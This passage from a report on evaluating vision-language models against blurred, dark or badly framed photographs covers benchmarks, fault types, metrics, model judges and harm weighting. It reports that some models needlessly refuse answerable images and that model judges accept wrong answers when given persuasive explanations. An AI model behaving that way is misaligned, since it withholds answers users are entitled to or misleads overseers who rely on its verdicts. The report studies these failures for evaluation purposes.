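The models' failures are meaningful because a photograph was included only if most of the five workers could caption it, which meant that people could still tell what it showed despite any blur or bad framing. But captioning was a looser standard than the one the models had to meet. A caption such as "a can of beans" counted toward including a photograph, while a model also had to give the brand and variety.

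The researchers closed much of this gap when they labelled the photographs, because they dropped any whose product they could not verify. This removed a third of the 1,696 faulty candidates and none of the clear ones. When the researchers were unsure, they could look for pictures of the product online, so some labels may include details that the photograph alone does not show. In one badly framed picture of a carton of soft drinks, the models had to supply the name Sprite, and all four named a different brand. It is reasonable to want a model to recognise Sprite from its packaging, but that is a different ability from reading the name.

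Filtering by people also hides several things that a user would care about:

- **How often a photograph is useless.** The dataset contains only photographs that people could describe, so it cannot show how often a user gets no answer because the picture is hopeless.
- **How often faults occur.** The researchers' selection rules determined that 61% of the photographs were faulty. GPT-4.1 was right about 84% of the whole dataset, but for someone with only 30% faulty photographs, the same results imply about 91%.
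- **What darkness does.** So few of the photographs were too dark, too bright or obstructed that Garg and colleagues left these faults out of the regression. Only 12 had a single fault other than blur, framing or rotation. The study therefore offers almost no evidence about the medicine box beside the bed at night.

Testers should establish answerability for R by asking the human readers the actual question. For the medicine box, the readers would see the same image file as the model and type the strength. Someone who types "50 mg" for a 5 mg box has not read the label correctly, however confident they feel. This check requires a reliable record of the right answer, which a bad photograph cannot supply. Participants could scan the barcode when they take the photograph, or a sighted helper could photograph the box again in good light.

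The threshold for agreement also affects which photographs stay in the test. Suppose a label is so faint that each reader has a 70% chance of reading it. The photograph will pass 84% of the time if three of five readers must succeed, but only 53% of the time if four must. The stricter rule removes more borderline photographs, so it tends to make every system look better. If testers publish the number of successful readers for each capture, others can apply their own threshold.

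Garg and colleagues note that paid workers have limited time and tend to move on quickly from difficult cases. Barbu and colleagues took the opposite approach to filtering, and told their checkers to reject a photograph only if it clearly broke the rules. They could keep photographs that people find hard because the photographers' instructions had already established what each one showed. But some of ObjectNet's photographs may be unanswerable as a result, which makes a model's failures on them harder to interpret.

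### Collections from smart glasses

A camera in a pair of glasses points wherever the wearer's head does and usually takes in a wide view, so the object of interest is often small or partly hidden. Three recent collections test VLMs on such pictures. *WearVQA* (Chang, Huang and colleagues) and *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) were written mostly by researchers at Meta, which sells the glasses they used. *SUPERGLASSES* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures taken with three brands of glasses.

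| | WearVQA | CRAG-MM | SuperGlasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,520 questions | 6,248 first-person images, plus 1,695 ordinary ones | 2,422 images and questions |
| Glasses | Ray-Ban Meta | Ray-Ban Meta | RayNeo, Xiaomi, Ray-Ban Meta |
| First-person images with a labelled fault | 54% | 18% | – |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | None | 89% | More than half |
| Best general-purpose system | GPT-4.1, 53% right | GPT-5, 63% right and 31% wrong | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 43% right |

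The scores in the last row are not comparable because GPT-5 could search the web in CRAG-MM, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the SuperGlasses questions without searching. Many of Gemini's failures could therefore come from missing knowledge. Some errors must also come from vision or reasoning, since the best model was right only half the time even on questions that needed no search.

The research teams largely chose the share of faulty images themselves. Wang and colleagues asked for 15% of the first-person images to be dim, blurred, cut off, partly hidden or rotated, and got 1,105 of 6,248, or 18%. Chang and colleagues also told their collectors to include faults, and 54% of their images have them. They report that this share matches what they see in production, which would make it a valuable estimate, but they publish no production figures to support this.

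The benchmark also excludes every question that all the main models answered correctly, to keep it difficult. This lowers the scores and can distort the measured effect of faults. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about clear pictures and 70 of 100 about faulty ones. If all the models answered 60 of the clear-picture questions and 40 of the faulty-picture questions correctly, removing those leaves the model with 30 right out of 40 and 30 right out of 60. The gap grows from 20 points to 25, although the model hasn't changed. With other numbers, the gap could shrink.

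With that caution, GPT-4o scored 58.5% on WearVQA's clear pictures and 45.5% on its faulty ones. It did worst, at 30.9%, when the object was too small in the frame. Most of the images are only about 720 by 1,280 pixels, a size the glasses can easily send over wifi. A phone user can move closer or zoom in, but someone wearing glasses may not think to do so, because they can see the object well enough themselves.

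The effect of low light differs between the two collections. GPT-4o scored 58.5% on WearVQA's dim pictures, the same as on the clear ones. Chang and colleagues suspect that in dim scenes, the light often falls on the main subject while the dark hides distractions. In CRAG-MM, low light was the most difficult fault. The best system scored 20% on a measure that subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones. The questions, the scoring or the amount of light could explain the difference, since both collections define low light in words and neither photographed the same scene at two light levels. The CRAG-MM results for individual faults may also rest on small samples, because there are only 300 dim pictures in all and the public test set contains about 30% of the data.

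None of the three collections is quite as realistic as VizWiz. Wang and colleagues sent paid collectors to photograph listed objects, and also had them wear the glasses during their daily lives. The second method is close to free capture, but the questions came later, from annotators and templates. Annotators also wrote Chang and colleagues' questions, and had to be able to answer each one from the picture. Paid annotators can write plausible questions about a picture, but they will rarely ask about something it doesn't show, whereas blind VizWiz users often did.

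Developers still rely on these collections. *JOVE ICE* (2026), a paper on a new system for AI glasses, uses both SuperGlasses and WearVQA. Its team also gathered questions from people wearing its own glasses, including 428 from everyday use, but these data are private.

### Consent and bystanders

Privacy affects which photographs a field test can contain. Of the 72,205 VizWiz questions, 48,169 came from users who had agreed to share them. Gurari and colleagues then removed 14,796 of these, about half because the question was missing or shorter than two words and the rest to protect people's privacy or safety. They excluded prescriptions as personal information, which removed some of the labels that a medicine test needs. They also removed another 578 pictures whose quality was so low that reviewers feared image processing could reveal personal details. These exclusions removed some of the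 photographs most relevant to robustness research.

Users' preferences may make the problem worse. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 56% said they would mostly or almost always use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, often because they would be embarrassed to discuss the matter with another person. People are also least likely to donate photographs of such private matters to a public dataset.

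Worn cameras record passers-by who never agreed to take part. The 37 participants in *Ego-EXTRA* (2025), a set of first-person recordings, signed forms agreeing to the recording, transcription and public release of their data, but passers-by cannot do this. Chang and colleagues allowed recording only in approved locations and pixelated all bystanders irreversibly. They prohibited recording in medical facilities, schools, courthouses, active places of worship and any situation with children present. They also recruited nobody from Illinois, Texas or Washington, presumably because of those states' laws on biometric data.

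These precautions are sensible, but because of them WearVQA cannot test how well glasses work in a clinic or a school, and the pixelated areas differ from anything a user's camera would record. Testers can fill some of the gaps with invented material, as Gurari and colleagues suggest. For the medicine label, they could print pharmacy stickers with fictional names and doses, put them on empty boxes, and ask people to photograph the boxes at home.

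## What counts as misreading a scene, and how to score it

A tester who has answerable captures with known right answers, from a studio or from people's homes, still has to mark the system's replies. R scores each reply as right or wrong, so it gives a zero both to a system that calls a 5 mg tablet 50 mg and to one that asks for a new photograph of a legible label, although the first reply is far more dangerous.

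### Five kinds of faulty answer

Suppose a medicine label reads "5 mg, one tablet at night, do not drink alcohol" and shows a past expiry date. The owner asks what it says and whether the medicine is still good. Or suppose a street photograph shows a pedestrian and a bicycle on a crossing and a red traffic light, and someone asks what is ahead and whether it is safe to go.

| Fault | Medicine label | Street scene |
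|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out the alcohol warning | Leaves out the pedestrian |
| Substitution | Gives the strength as 50 mg | Calls the bicycle a motorcycle |
| Invention | Adds "take with food", which is not on the label | Mentions a bus that is not there |
| False judgement | Reads the expiry date correctly but says the medicine is in date | Mentions the pedestrian and the red light but says it is safe to go |
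| Needless refusal | "I can't read this", although people can | "I can't tell", although people can |

Omission, substitution, invention and false judgement are all semantic misinterpretations. A model that refuses needlessly makes no false claim about the scene, but it leaves the user without an answer that the picture contains. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) sorts errors in automatic X-ray reports into similar categories of omission, fabrication and inaccuracy.

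Some errors are hard to classify. "50 mg" leaves out the true strength and adds a false one, so a careless marker could count it as both an omission and an invention. A simple rule is to call it a substitution if the false statement describes something that is really there. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, used follow-up questions to settle such cases. If a model's description left out a flashlight, for instance, they could ask whether the person near the wall was holding anything, and then what it was. The replies show whether the model missed the object, misnamed it, or recognised it but did not mention it. On 200 clear images, recent models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 made very few of these errors, so a test of current systems will probably need difficult captures to find many.

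Follow-up questions reveal more about what a model will say than about what it has detected. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) describes a model that answered that there was no spoon in a picture, although its internal attention was on the spoon. The paper attributes many omissions to low confidence in linking what the model has detected to a word. Scoring should be based on the reply, because the user never sees the attention map.

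Omissions also depend heavily on the question. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. The models mentioned the life-threatening finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but GPT-4o mentioned it in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. In a similar test with images, GPT-4o never mentioned a star pasted onto a chest image when asked to count ribs, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything. Among newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the life-threatening finding almost every time under a narrow instruction, while Claude Opus 4.8 still reported it in 83% to 96% of cases.

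It is debatable whether a model that answers only what was asked has made an error. If someone asks only for the strength of a tablet, few people would mark down an answer that left out the alcohol warning, but many would mark down one that left out "recalled by the manufacturer". Testers therefore need to list, before the test, what each answer must mention. They can also give the photograph and the answer to a second model and ask it to look for anything important that is missing. In a small trial by Shin on 24 of the written cases, the second model identified every omitted finding, but it also raised false alerts in three of 24 cases without a hidden danger.

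Models can misjudge a scene more often than they fail to see what is in it. *SafetyALFRED* (2026), which tests planning for household tasks, marked 162 responses by hand. The most common error was ignoring a hazard that the model had identified when asked about it directly, and the second most common was failing to notice the hazard at all.

A model's rate of needless refusal is meaningful only alongside its rate of correct refusal. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA correctly flagged 96.7% of unanswerable questions, but it also called almost all the answerable ones unanswerable. The opposite fault, answering when the model should decline, seems to be more common. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that three leading VLMs rarely declined under ordinary instructions and tried to answer even from degraded evidence.

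A single accuracy figure doesn't show these differences or what would fix the problem. A sharper camera might fix substitutions, but it won't help a system that reads the expiry date correctly and then compares it wrongly with today's date. Accuracy on a direct question such as "What strength is it?" also doesn't measure whether the system leaves out an alcohol warning, since the question is only about strength.

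### Three rates for street scenes

*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, 2026) proposed three separate rates for driving scenes. For each image, G is the set of object types present, C is the set of safety-critical types in G, and M is the set of types the model mentions.

- **Hallucination rate:** HR = average over all images of |M \ G| / |M|, where M \ G contains the kinds mentioned but not present. (A tiny constant in the denominator avoids division by zero.)
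- **Critical omission rate:** COR = share of images in which at least one member of C is missing from M.
- **Safety misinterpretation rate:** SMR = share of images in which the answer to a question such as "Is it safe to proceed forward?" differs from the reference answer.

Here is a calculation with five invented images, one for each kind of fault. Pedestrians, bicycles, traffic lights and traffic signs count as critical.

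| Present | Mentioned | Invented share | Critical kind missing | Safe to proceed? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pedestrian, traffic light | Car, traffic light | 0 | Yes | No | "No" |
| Car, bicycle | Car, motorcycle | 1/2 | Yes | No | "No" |
| Car, traffic sign | Car, traffic sign, bus | 1/3 | No | Yes | "Yes" |
| Car, pedestrian | Car, pedestrian | 0 | No | No | "Yes" |
| Car, traffic light | Car, traffic light | 0 | No | Yes | "It is hard to say" |

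HR is (1/2 + 1/3) / 5 ≈ 0.17, COR is 2/5 = 0.40 and SMR is 2/5 = 0.40. Substituting a motorcycle for a bicycle raises both HR and COR. Cheng and Li count non-committal answers to the safety question as failures, so SMR gives equal weight to driving at a pedestrian and hesitating at a clear junction.

They applied the rates to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken from a car. Instead of taking new photographs, they used software to blur the existing ones, darken them and add noise, or cover a random rectangle, each at three strengths. CLIP and SigLIP, which match pictures with text but cannot generate it, chose the K best-fitting names from a list of objects. Qwen2-VL wrote free text, which a program searched for keywords. All three models are now old, but the results are useful as a test of the metrics. Each cell below gives HR, COR and SMR in that order.

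| Condition | CLIP | SigLIP | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2-VL safety answers that the program could parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.17, 0.94, 0.58 | 0.10, 0.92, 0.80 | 0.12, 0.72, 1.00 | 4% |
| Darkest | 0.22, 0.94, 0.78 | 0.12, 0.86, 0.74 | 0.15, 0.70, 1.00 | 10% |
| Moderate motion blur | 0.25, 1.00, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.86, 0.89 | 0.20, 0.76, 1.00 | 16% |
| A quarter of the image covered | 0.12, 0.84, 0.32 | 0.06, 0.78, 0.88 | 0.09, 0.78, 0.98 | 22% |

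Nearly all the COR and SMR values are multiples of 0.02, which suggests a sample of about 50 images. If so, a change of 0.02 corresponds to one image, and the margin of error on a rate near 0.5 is about 14 percentage points.

### Testing the metrics on their own results

CLIP omits something critical in 94% of clear images, so its omission rate can rise very little when image quality gets worse. This is a ceiling effect, and InternVL3.5's tiny drop in RoboStressBench is the corresponding floor effect.

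Part of the ceiling comes from the definition, which counts an image as a failure if even one critical kind is missing. A city street often contains several. A system that mentions each of four critical kinds half the time, independently, fails on 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% of images, and one that mentions each 90% of the time still fails on 34%. Cheng and Li also do not state the K they used for CLIP and SigLIP. If K were 3 and a street had four critical kinds, every such image would fail. The average share of critical kinds missed would be a more sensitive measure. Having people describe the same photographs would also help, since many would not mention every traffic sign.

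Covering a quarter of the image with a black rectangle lowered CLIP's COR from 0.94 to 0.84. The rectangle cannot make a pedestrian easier to see, and objects hidden behind it still count as present. It may have changed the order in which CLIP ranked the names, but whatever the cause, COR was measuring something other than the loss of evidence.

Stranger still, CLIP's safety error rate falls from 0.58 on clear images to 0.24 under moderate blur. Cheng and Li take this as a sign of unstable reasoning, not of robustness, but CLIP may simply be giving the same answer every time. If 76% of the scenes are unsafe and blur makes CLIP always answer "unsafe", its error rate will be 0.24. Checking this would require the share of scenes with each label, which they do not give. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found such an imbalance in one driving dataset,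 where "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's next move. Reporting separate rates for unsafe scenes called safe and safe scenes called unsafe would reveal a constant answer.

Qwen2-VL's error rate of 1.00 on clear images comes mostly from answers the program could not parse. It extracted a yes or no from only 4% of the answers and counted the other 96% as errors regardless of content. Across all ten conditions, the program parsed an average of 12% of answers, and only 0.6% of all answers were correct. That is about one in 20 of the parsed answers, whereas random guessing on a yes-or-no question would get about half right. A result so far below chance points to a fault in the labels, the wording or the parser at least as much as in the model.

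Keyword matching can both overcount and undercount mentions. A simple matcher counts "No pedestrians are visible" as a mention of pedestrians, and it may record an omission for "Two people are crossing" if none of those words is on its list. In Shin's radiology cases, a keyword program found fewer omissions than two language models that read the full answers. Testers can reduce the problem by asking for answers in a fixed format, and they should publish the share of answers that the program failed to parse.

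Whether an answer of "uncertain" is an error depends on the image. Cheng and Li show a GPT-family model that answered "uncertain" when a large black area hid the middle of the road, and they present this as unreliable. For a driver, it is surely the best available answer. The same answer about a clear, empty road would be a needless refusal. Testers should record "no decision" as a third outcome, then use people's answers to the same image to decide whether it is a fault.

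Cheng and Li's main conclusion is that the quality of image segmentation, in which software labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on, poorly predicts errors in VLMs' answers. Their experiment cannot establish this, though it may well be true, because one would also expect a weak correlation if the error rates were near their ceiling or caused by a parser. Scoring omission, invention and safety judgement separately is still a good idea, and better than using a single accuracy figure.

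### From CHAIR and POPE to HalDec-Bench

Measures of invented objects are older than today's VLMs. CHAIR, from 2018, compares the objects named in a caption with a list of those in the image. As Vo sets out, it has two versions:

CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Cheng and Li's hallucination rate is essentially CHAIR_i averaged over images. A model can improve its score on either metric by describing less, because a caption like "a street" contains no invented objects. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) therefore recommends also reporting an F1 score, which falls when a caption omits objects.

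POPE, from 2023, tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". The usual version has 500 images, each with questions about three objects that are present and three that are absent. In the hardest variant, the absent objects are ones that often appear with objects in the image, such as a fork when the image shows a plate. Direct questions avoid the need to parse captions, but they don't test whether a model would mention an object unprompted.

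The answer key also had more errors than it appeared to. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel every image. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. With corrected labels, the model ranked first of 17 by average F1 fell to tenth, and the model ranked twelfth rose to second. Many models already scored above 90% on both kinds of question, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

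CHAIR and POPE are still in use, often with models from the same period. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026), for example, tests a way to reduce hallucination on LLaVA-1.5 and two other early models. Some successors are harder versions of POPE that keep its format. Neuhaus and Hein recommend DASH-B, in which the absent objects are more difficult to rule out. *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) lists H-POPE, which covers attributes such as colour, and ROPE, which covers several objects at once.

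*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) is a more thorough successor that uses the errors models actually make in long descriptions. It collects about 104,000 sentences from models' captions, each marked by people as correct or incorrect. It also sorts the errors by type, including wrong attributes, numbers, directions, relations and text. Even GPT-5 made an error in 6.5% of its sentences.

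The benchmark tests how well other models find these errors. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a random correct sentence a higher score than a random incorrect one, so guessing gets 50%. The best detector, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 79.8%, but only 54.2% on captions it had written itself. Detectors were especially weak on wrong numbers and directions. HalDec-Bench is a large improvement over a list of 80 object types, but it provides little evidence about medicine labels, because text errors are the rarest type. It also scores only what a caption contains, so it cannot find omissions.

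### Scores that compare words or vectors

Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE compare a caption's words with those of a reference written by a person. If the reference is "The label says 5 mg, take one tablet daily", the answer "The label says 50 mg, take one tablet daily" shares eight of its nine words but gives ten times the dose. "Strength: five milligrams. Swallow a single pill each day" is correct but shares none, so any score based on shared words will rate it below the wrong answer.

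The same thing happens with longer texts. In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) assembled 30 cases in which three radiologists agreed on how to rank several versions of an X-ray report. BLEU matched their ranking in four cases and ROUGE-L in two. In driving, Xie and colleagues found that models received similar scores with clear pictures and with no picture, because plausible sentences about traffic resemble the reference whatever the road looks like. Garg and colleagues marked their product descriptions by hand partly for this reason.

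Newer scores turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close the two lists are, which copes with paraphrase. Murlidaran and Eckstein found that this kind of score agreed with individual human raters better than the raters agreed with one another. But they tested it on one-sentence descriptions by three older models, which often made gross mistakes, such as mentioning a frisbee that was not there. Changing 5 to 50 adds a single character and would probably change the embedding very little.

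Image-text similarity measures how well a caption fits the picture, without using a reference. CLIP-type models reduce the whole image and the whole sentence to one list of numbers each, so a wrong detail in an otherwise fitting sentence can easily be lost. Saito and colleagues tested two matching models on HalDec-Bench, and both did hardly better than guessing, with BLIP scoring 52.6% and TripletCLIP 52.0%.

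### When the judge is a model

Many testers now have a second model mark the answers. It can recognise that "five milligrams" means "5 mg", but it may let errors through. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge a proposed answer to a question about an image, without giving them the correct answer. The models rejected only 42.4% of the wrong answers, and 29.7% when the same answers came with a plausible explanation.

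Explanations made the judges accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed, from 58.3% to under 57%. Anyone checking only accuracy would have missed the problem. The effect persisted on noisy and compressed images, so it matters for robustness tests, but it varied between judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strictest of the six commercial judges, rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and slightly more with one.

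A lenient judge can also hide a loss of robustness. Suppose a system reads 90% of labels correctly at the desk and 70% beside the bed. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and b the share of wrong ones. If p is the true accuracy, the judge accepts

s = a · p + b · (1 − p)

Cai and colleagues' averages without explanations are a = 76.7% and b = 57.6%. At these rates, the judge would accept 74.8% of the desk answers and 71.0% of the bedside ones, so a real drop of 20 points in accuracy would appear as a drop of less than 4. A tester can estimate a and b by marking a sample by hand, then calculate the accuracy as p = (s − b) / (a − b), where s is the share of answers the judge accepts. Both rates need separate estimates for desk and bedside, since the judge may be more lenient when the picture is dark.

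These averages come from difficult questions and include some very small judges. On 70 easier questions, the judges rejected 84% of wrong answers, but only 77% when the answers came with a persuasive explanation. A judge that also receives the right answer has a much simpler task because it only has to compare two texts, but it can still be too lenient. In *MemLens* (2026), one judge accepted short, partly matching answers that human raters and another judge rejected.

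Judges that choose between two answers have a different weakness, which can lead them to reject correct refusals. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that such judges tended to pick the answer with more information. Their accuracy was 40.6 to 59.0 points lower when that answer was wrong than when it was right. Taking the image away lowered their accuracy by less than five points. In one example, the judge preferred an invented name for a park to the correct reply that the picture did not show it. A judge with this bias would prefer a made-up dose to "I can't read the label". The judges in this study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer current, but newer ones may have the same problem.

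Judges can be too harsh as well. *Grounded Human-Attributed Description and Activity Recognition in Videos* (2026) shows a caption that got the lowest score because it uniquely identified a person. The paper advises using such scores to compare models, not as absolute measures.

A tester can avoid most of this for a medicine label by asking for the name, strength and expiry date separately and comparing each with the known value. Judges are more useful for free descriptions, provided they are given the right answer and people check a sample of their verdicts. The report should then give the share of wrong answers the judge accepted and the share of right answers it rejected.

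### Weighting errors by the user's decision

Counting the five faults separately leaves the tester with five numbers per system. To combine them, one can weight each fault by the harm it does to the user's decision:

cost per capture = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₅n₅) / N

where n is how often each fault occurs, w is its weight and N is the number of answerable captures. A convenient unit is the nuisance of taking one more photograph. Imagine two systems that each describe 90 of 100 labels correctly to someone about to take a tablet:

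| Fault | Weight | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Invention: "take with food" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Omission: alcohol warning | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| False judgement: expired medicine called in date | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Substitution: ten times the dose | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| **Accuracy** | | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Cost per capture** | | **0.31** | **4.83** |

System D does over 15 times as much harm. A system that refused to give any label would have a harm score of 1.00 per capture, so with these weights System D is worse than no system.

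The weights should depend on the decision being made, not on the type of fault. For someone clearing out old medicines, a wrong judgement about the expiry date matters most, and a wrong strength hardly matters. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that sells a medical system, also proposes different weights for emergency triage, where missing an acute finding is the main danger, and for cancer follow-up, where precise description and comparison matter more.

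The weights are somewhat arbitrary, and a developer could choose ones that make its own product win. Testers should therefore fix the weights before they see any results, together with people who use the system and people who understand the harm. Plain accuracy is also arbitrary, because it gives every error a weight of 1, and few people would agree that a tenfold overdose is as bad as needing a second photograph.

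There is also some evidence that sensible weights improve a score. Baharoon and colleagues worked with heart and lung radiologists to set weights of 1 for urgent findings, 0.5 for those that change treatment, 0.25 for minor ones and 0 for harmless ones. They compared error counts with the number of significant errors that six radiologists had found in the same reports. Weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80. This is modest support, because the test covered only 50 cases and a count that ignores harmless errors naturally comes closer to a count of significant ones.

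The exact weights often do not matter. System C comes out ahead under any weights that follow the table's order of severity, unless all five weights are equal. A tester can check this by adding up each system's faults from the bottom row upwards. At every step, System D's running total is at least as high as System C's.

Suppose System E gets only 80 labels right but refuses the other 20. Its penalty is 0.20, lower than System C's 0.31, even though its accuracy is ten points lower. This ranking depends on how serious it is to leave out the alcohol warning. If that is worse than having to take nine extra photographs, System E is better. Otherwise, System C is at least as good. Readers can judge this for themselves only if the tester publishes the separate counts. *Beyond Report Imitation* (2026), on ultrasound reports, calls its weighted score a proxy and also gives the figures for missed,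 wrong and unsupported findings.

Heavy weights also make the score depend on a few rare events. One more tenfold dose error among the 100 captures would raise System D's penalty by 1.00, more than three times System C's entire penalty.

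## Measuring how answers and confidence change between captures

After marking every answer, the tester compares those from the bright desk with those from the bedside. In a paired comparison, the system gets the same question about the same box under both conditions, so the tester can see how each answer changes, as well as how the average changes.

Every pair belongs in one of four cells. The table gives the share in each cell for the BENCH-C benchmark, pooled across 13 VLMs. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced BENCH-C, which is built from clean pictures and digitally corrupted copies.

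| | Right on the corrupted picture | Wrong on the corrupted picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right on the clean picture** | 39.91% | 12.04% | 51.95% |
| **Wrong on the clean picture** | 4.82% | 43.23% | 48.05% |
| **Total** | 44.73% | 55.27% | 100% |

Several measures follow from it:

- **Accuracy drop:** 51.95 − 44.73 = 7.22 percentage points, which is also 12.04 − 4.82.
- **Accuracy ratio:** 44.73 / 51.95 ≈ 0.86.
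- **Flips:** 12.04 + 4.82 = 16.86% of pairs changed from right to wrong or the reverse.
- **Loss among right answers:** 12.04 / 51.95 ≈ 23%.

The models dropped 7 points and lost 23% of the answers they had got right. Someone who has come to trust a system at the desk will care more about the second figure.

Agreement with the first answer is the share of pairs in which the model picks the same option both times, whether right or wrong. It averaged about 76% across the 13 models, so about 24% of answers changed. About 17% went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the remaining 7% or so went from one wrong answer to another. For example, a system might read a 5 mg label as "50 mg" at the desk and "25 mg" at the bedside.

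With a real camera, some answers will change even if the light doesn't, because no two captures are identical. A tester can measure this by photographing each box twice at the desk. If 4% of answers go from right to wrong between the two desk captures and 12% between desk and bedside, only about 8 of the 12 points are due to the bedside conditions.

### Ratios that flatter weak models

The accuracy ratio seems fairer than the drop because it allows for different starting points, but it can still make a poor model look robust. These are two of the models in BENCH-C:

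| | Emu3-Chat | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 35.2% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 31.1% | 55.2% |
| Drop in points | 4.1 | 11.5 |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Ratio after subtracting 25 points for guessing | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Emu3 has the smaller drop and the higher ratio, but Qwen gives far more correct answers on the corrupted pictures. Some of Emu3's correct answers are lucky guesses, and corruption doesn't make guessing less accurate. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%. Subtracting 25 points from each model's accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures would give Qwen the higher ratio, although the proper correction depends on how many options each question has.

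Saxena and colleagues subtract what the model scores with no picture at all, which also removes answers it can work out from the question. Their relative corruption error is

RCE = drop / (accuracy on clean pictures − accuracy without pictures)

Strong enlargement lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 26.3 points on MMBench and 7.4 on MMMU-Pro. The pictures had raised its score by 48.2 points on MMBench but only 7.1 on MMMU-Pro, so the drops were 55% and 104% of those gains. The smaller drop, on MMMU-Pro, therefore erased the entire gain. With so small a gain, though, a handful of questions can change the percentage considerably.

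### How BENCH-C chose its questions

Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks. They applied 19 digital corruptions, covering brightness and colour, blur, noise, weather and digital artefacts, at five strengths each. Three small VLMs answered the questions, and the team kept the 1,750 on which all three models' answers varied with corruption strength. From these they selected 849, favouring questions whose answers changed often and whose content differed from the rest, which gave 80,655 corrupted versions (849 × 19 × 5). The main test used 13 open models, all from 2025 or earlier.

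This selection makes the benchmark efficient, because a question that every model answers the same way under every corruption can't distinguish between the models. It also inflates the number of flips. On Saxena and colleagues' MMBench questions, which they did not select for sensitivity, right-to-wrong flips ranged from 1.8% of answers at the lowest strength to 6.3% at the highest, and wrong-to-right flips from 1.1% to 1.8%. Sui and colleagues say that BENCH-C does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

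### The Robustness Alignment Score

A model can keep giving the right answer while coming close to choosing another. To detect this, Sui and colleagues compare the probabilities the model gives to all the options before and after corruption. They calculate their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) in four steps.

1. Calculate the mismatch C between confidence and correctness. If the top option is right, C is 1 minus its probability. If the top option is wrong, C is its probability.
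2. Calculate the spread S, which is the entropy of the probabilities divided by its maximum. S is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equal.
3. Subtract the clean values from the corrupted ones to get ΔC and ΔS.
4. Combine them, where (z)₊ means z if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

RAS = −ΔC − (ΔC)₊ · (−ΔS)₊ − (ΔS)₊ · (−ΔC)₊

The first product is an extra penalty for a mismatch that grows while the model becomes more decided. The second reduces the credit for an improvement that comes with more hesitation. Here is an invented case in which a model chooses between four strengths for a 5 mg tablet:

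| | Desk | Bedside, still right | Bedside, confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 85% | 40% | 3% |
| 10 mg | 5% | 15% | 1% |
| 25 mg | 5% | 15% | 1% |
| 50 mg | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| C | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| S | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| ΔC | – | +0.45 | +0.80 |
| ΔS | – | +0.51 | −0.25 |
| **RAS** | – | **−0.45** | **−1.00** |

In the middle column, accuracy and agreement do not change, but RAS shows that confidence in the right answer has fallen by more than half. In the last column, the penalty for greater certainty adds 0.20 to a loss of 0.80.

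RAS measures how well confidence matches correctness, so an unsure wrong answer can score higher than an unsure right one. If the bedside probabilities were 36% for 50 mg and 35% for 5 mg, the answer would be wrong, but C would be only 0.36 and RAS would be −0.21, which is better than the −0.45 for the right answer at 40%. RAS should therefore always be reported with accuracy.

In BENCH-C itself, answers that stayed right lost little support on average. Their probability fell by about 2 points and their RAS averaged −0.019, compared with −0.709 for right answers that became wrong. Weighted by how often each case occurs, answers that stayed right account for only about a tenth of the overall score of −0.080. The average may conceal some large individual losses.

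RAS also ranks the models much as the accuracy drop does, with no model's rank differing by more than two places. Qwen2.5-VL comes last on both lists, partly because it had the most correct answers to lose, even though its accuracy on corrupted pictures was the highest. On the questions that each model first answered correctly, Gemma3 and Idefics3 did worse than Qwen2.5-VL. RAS is probably more useful for finding fragile answers within one model than for ranking models.

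Applying it to the medicine label raises further problems. BENCH-C changes one thing at a time in a saved image, but a bedside photograph may be dim, blurred and noisy at once. The calculation also needs a fixed list of options with a probability for each, which a system that replies in free text does not have.

### When damage raises accuracy

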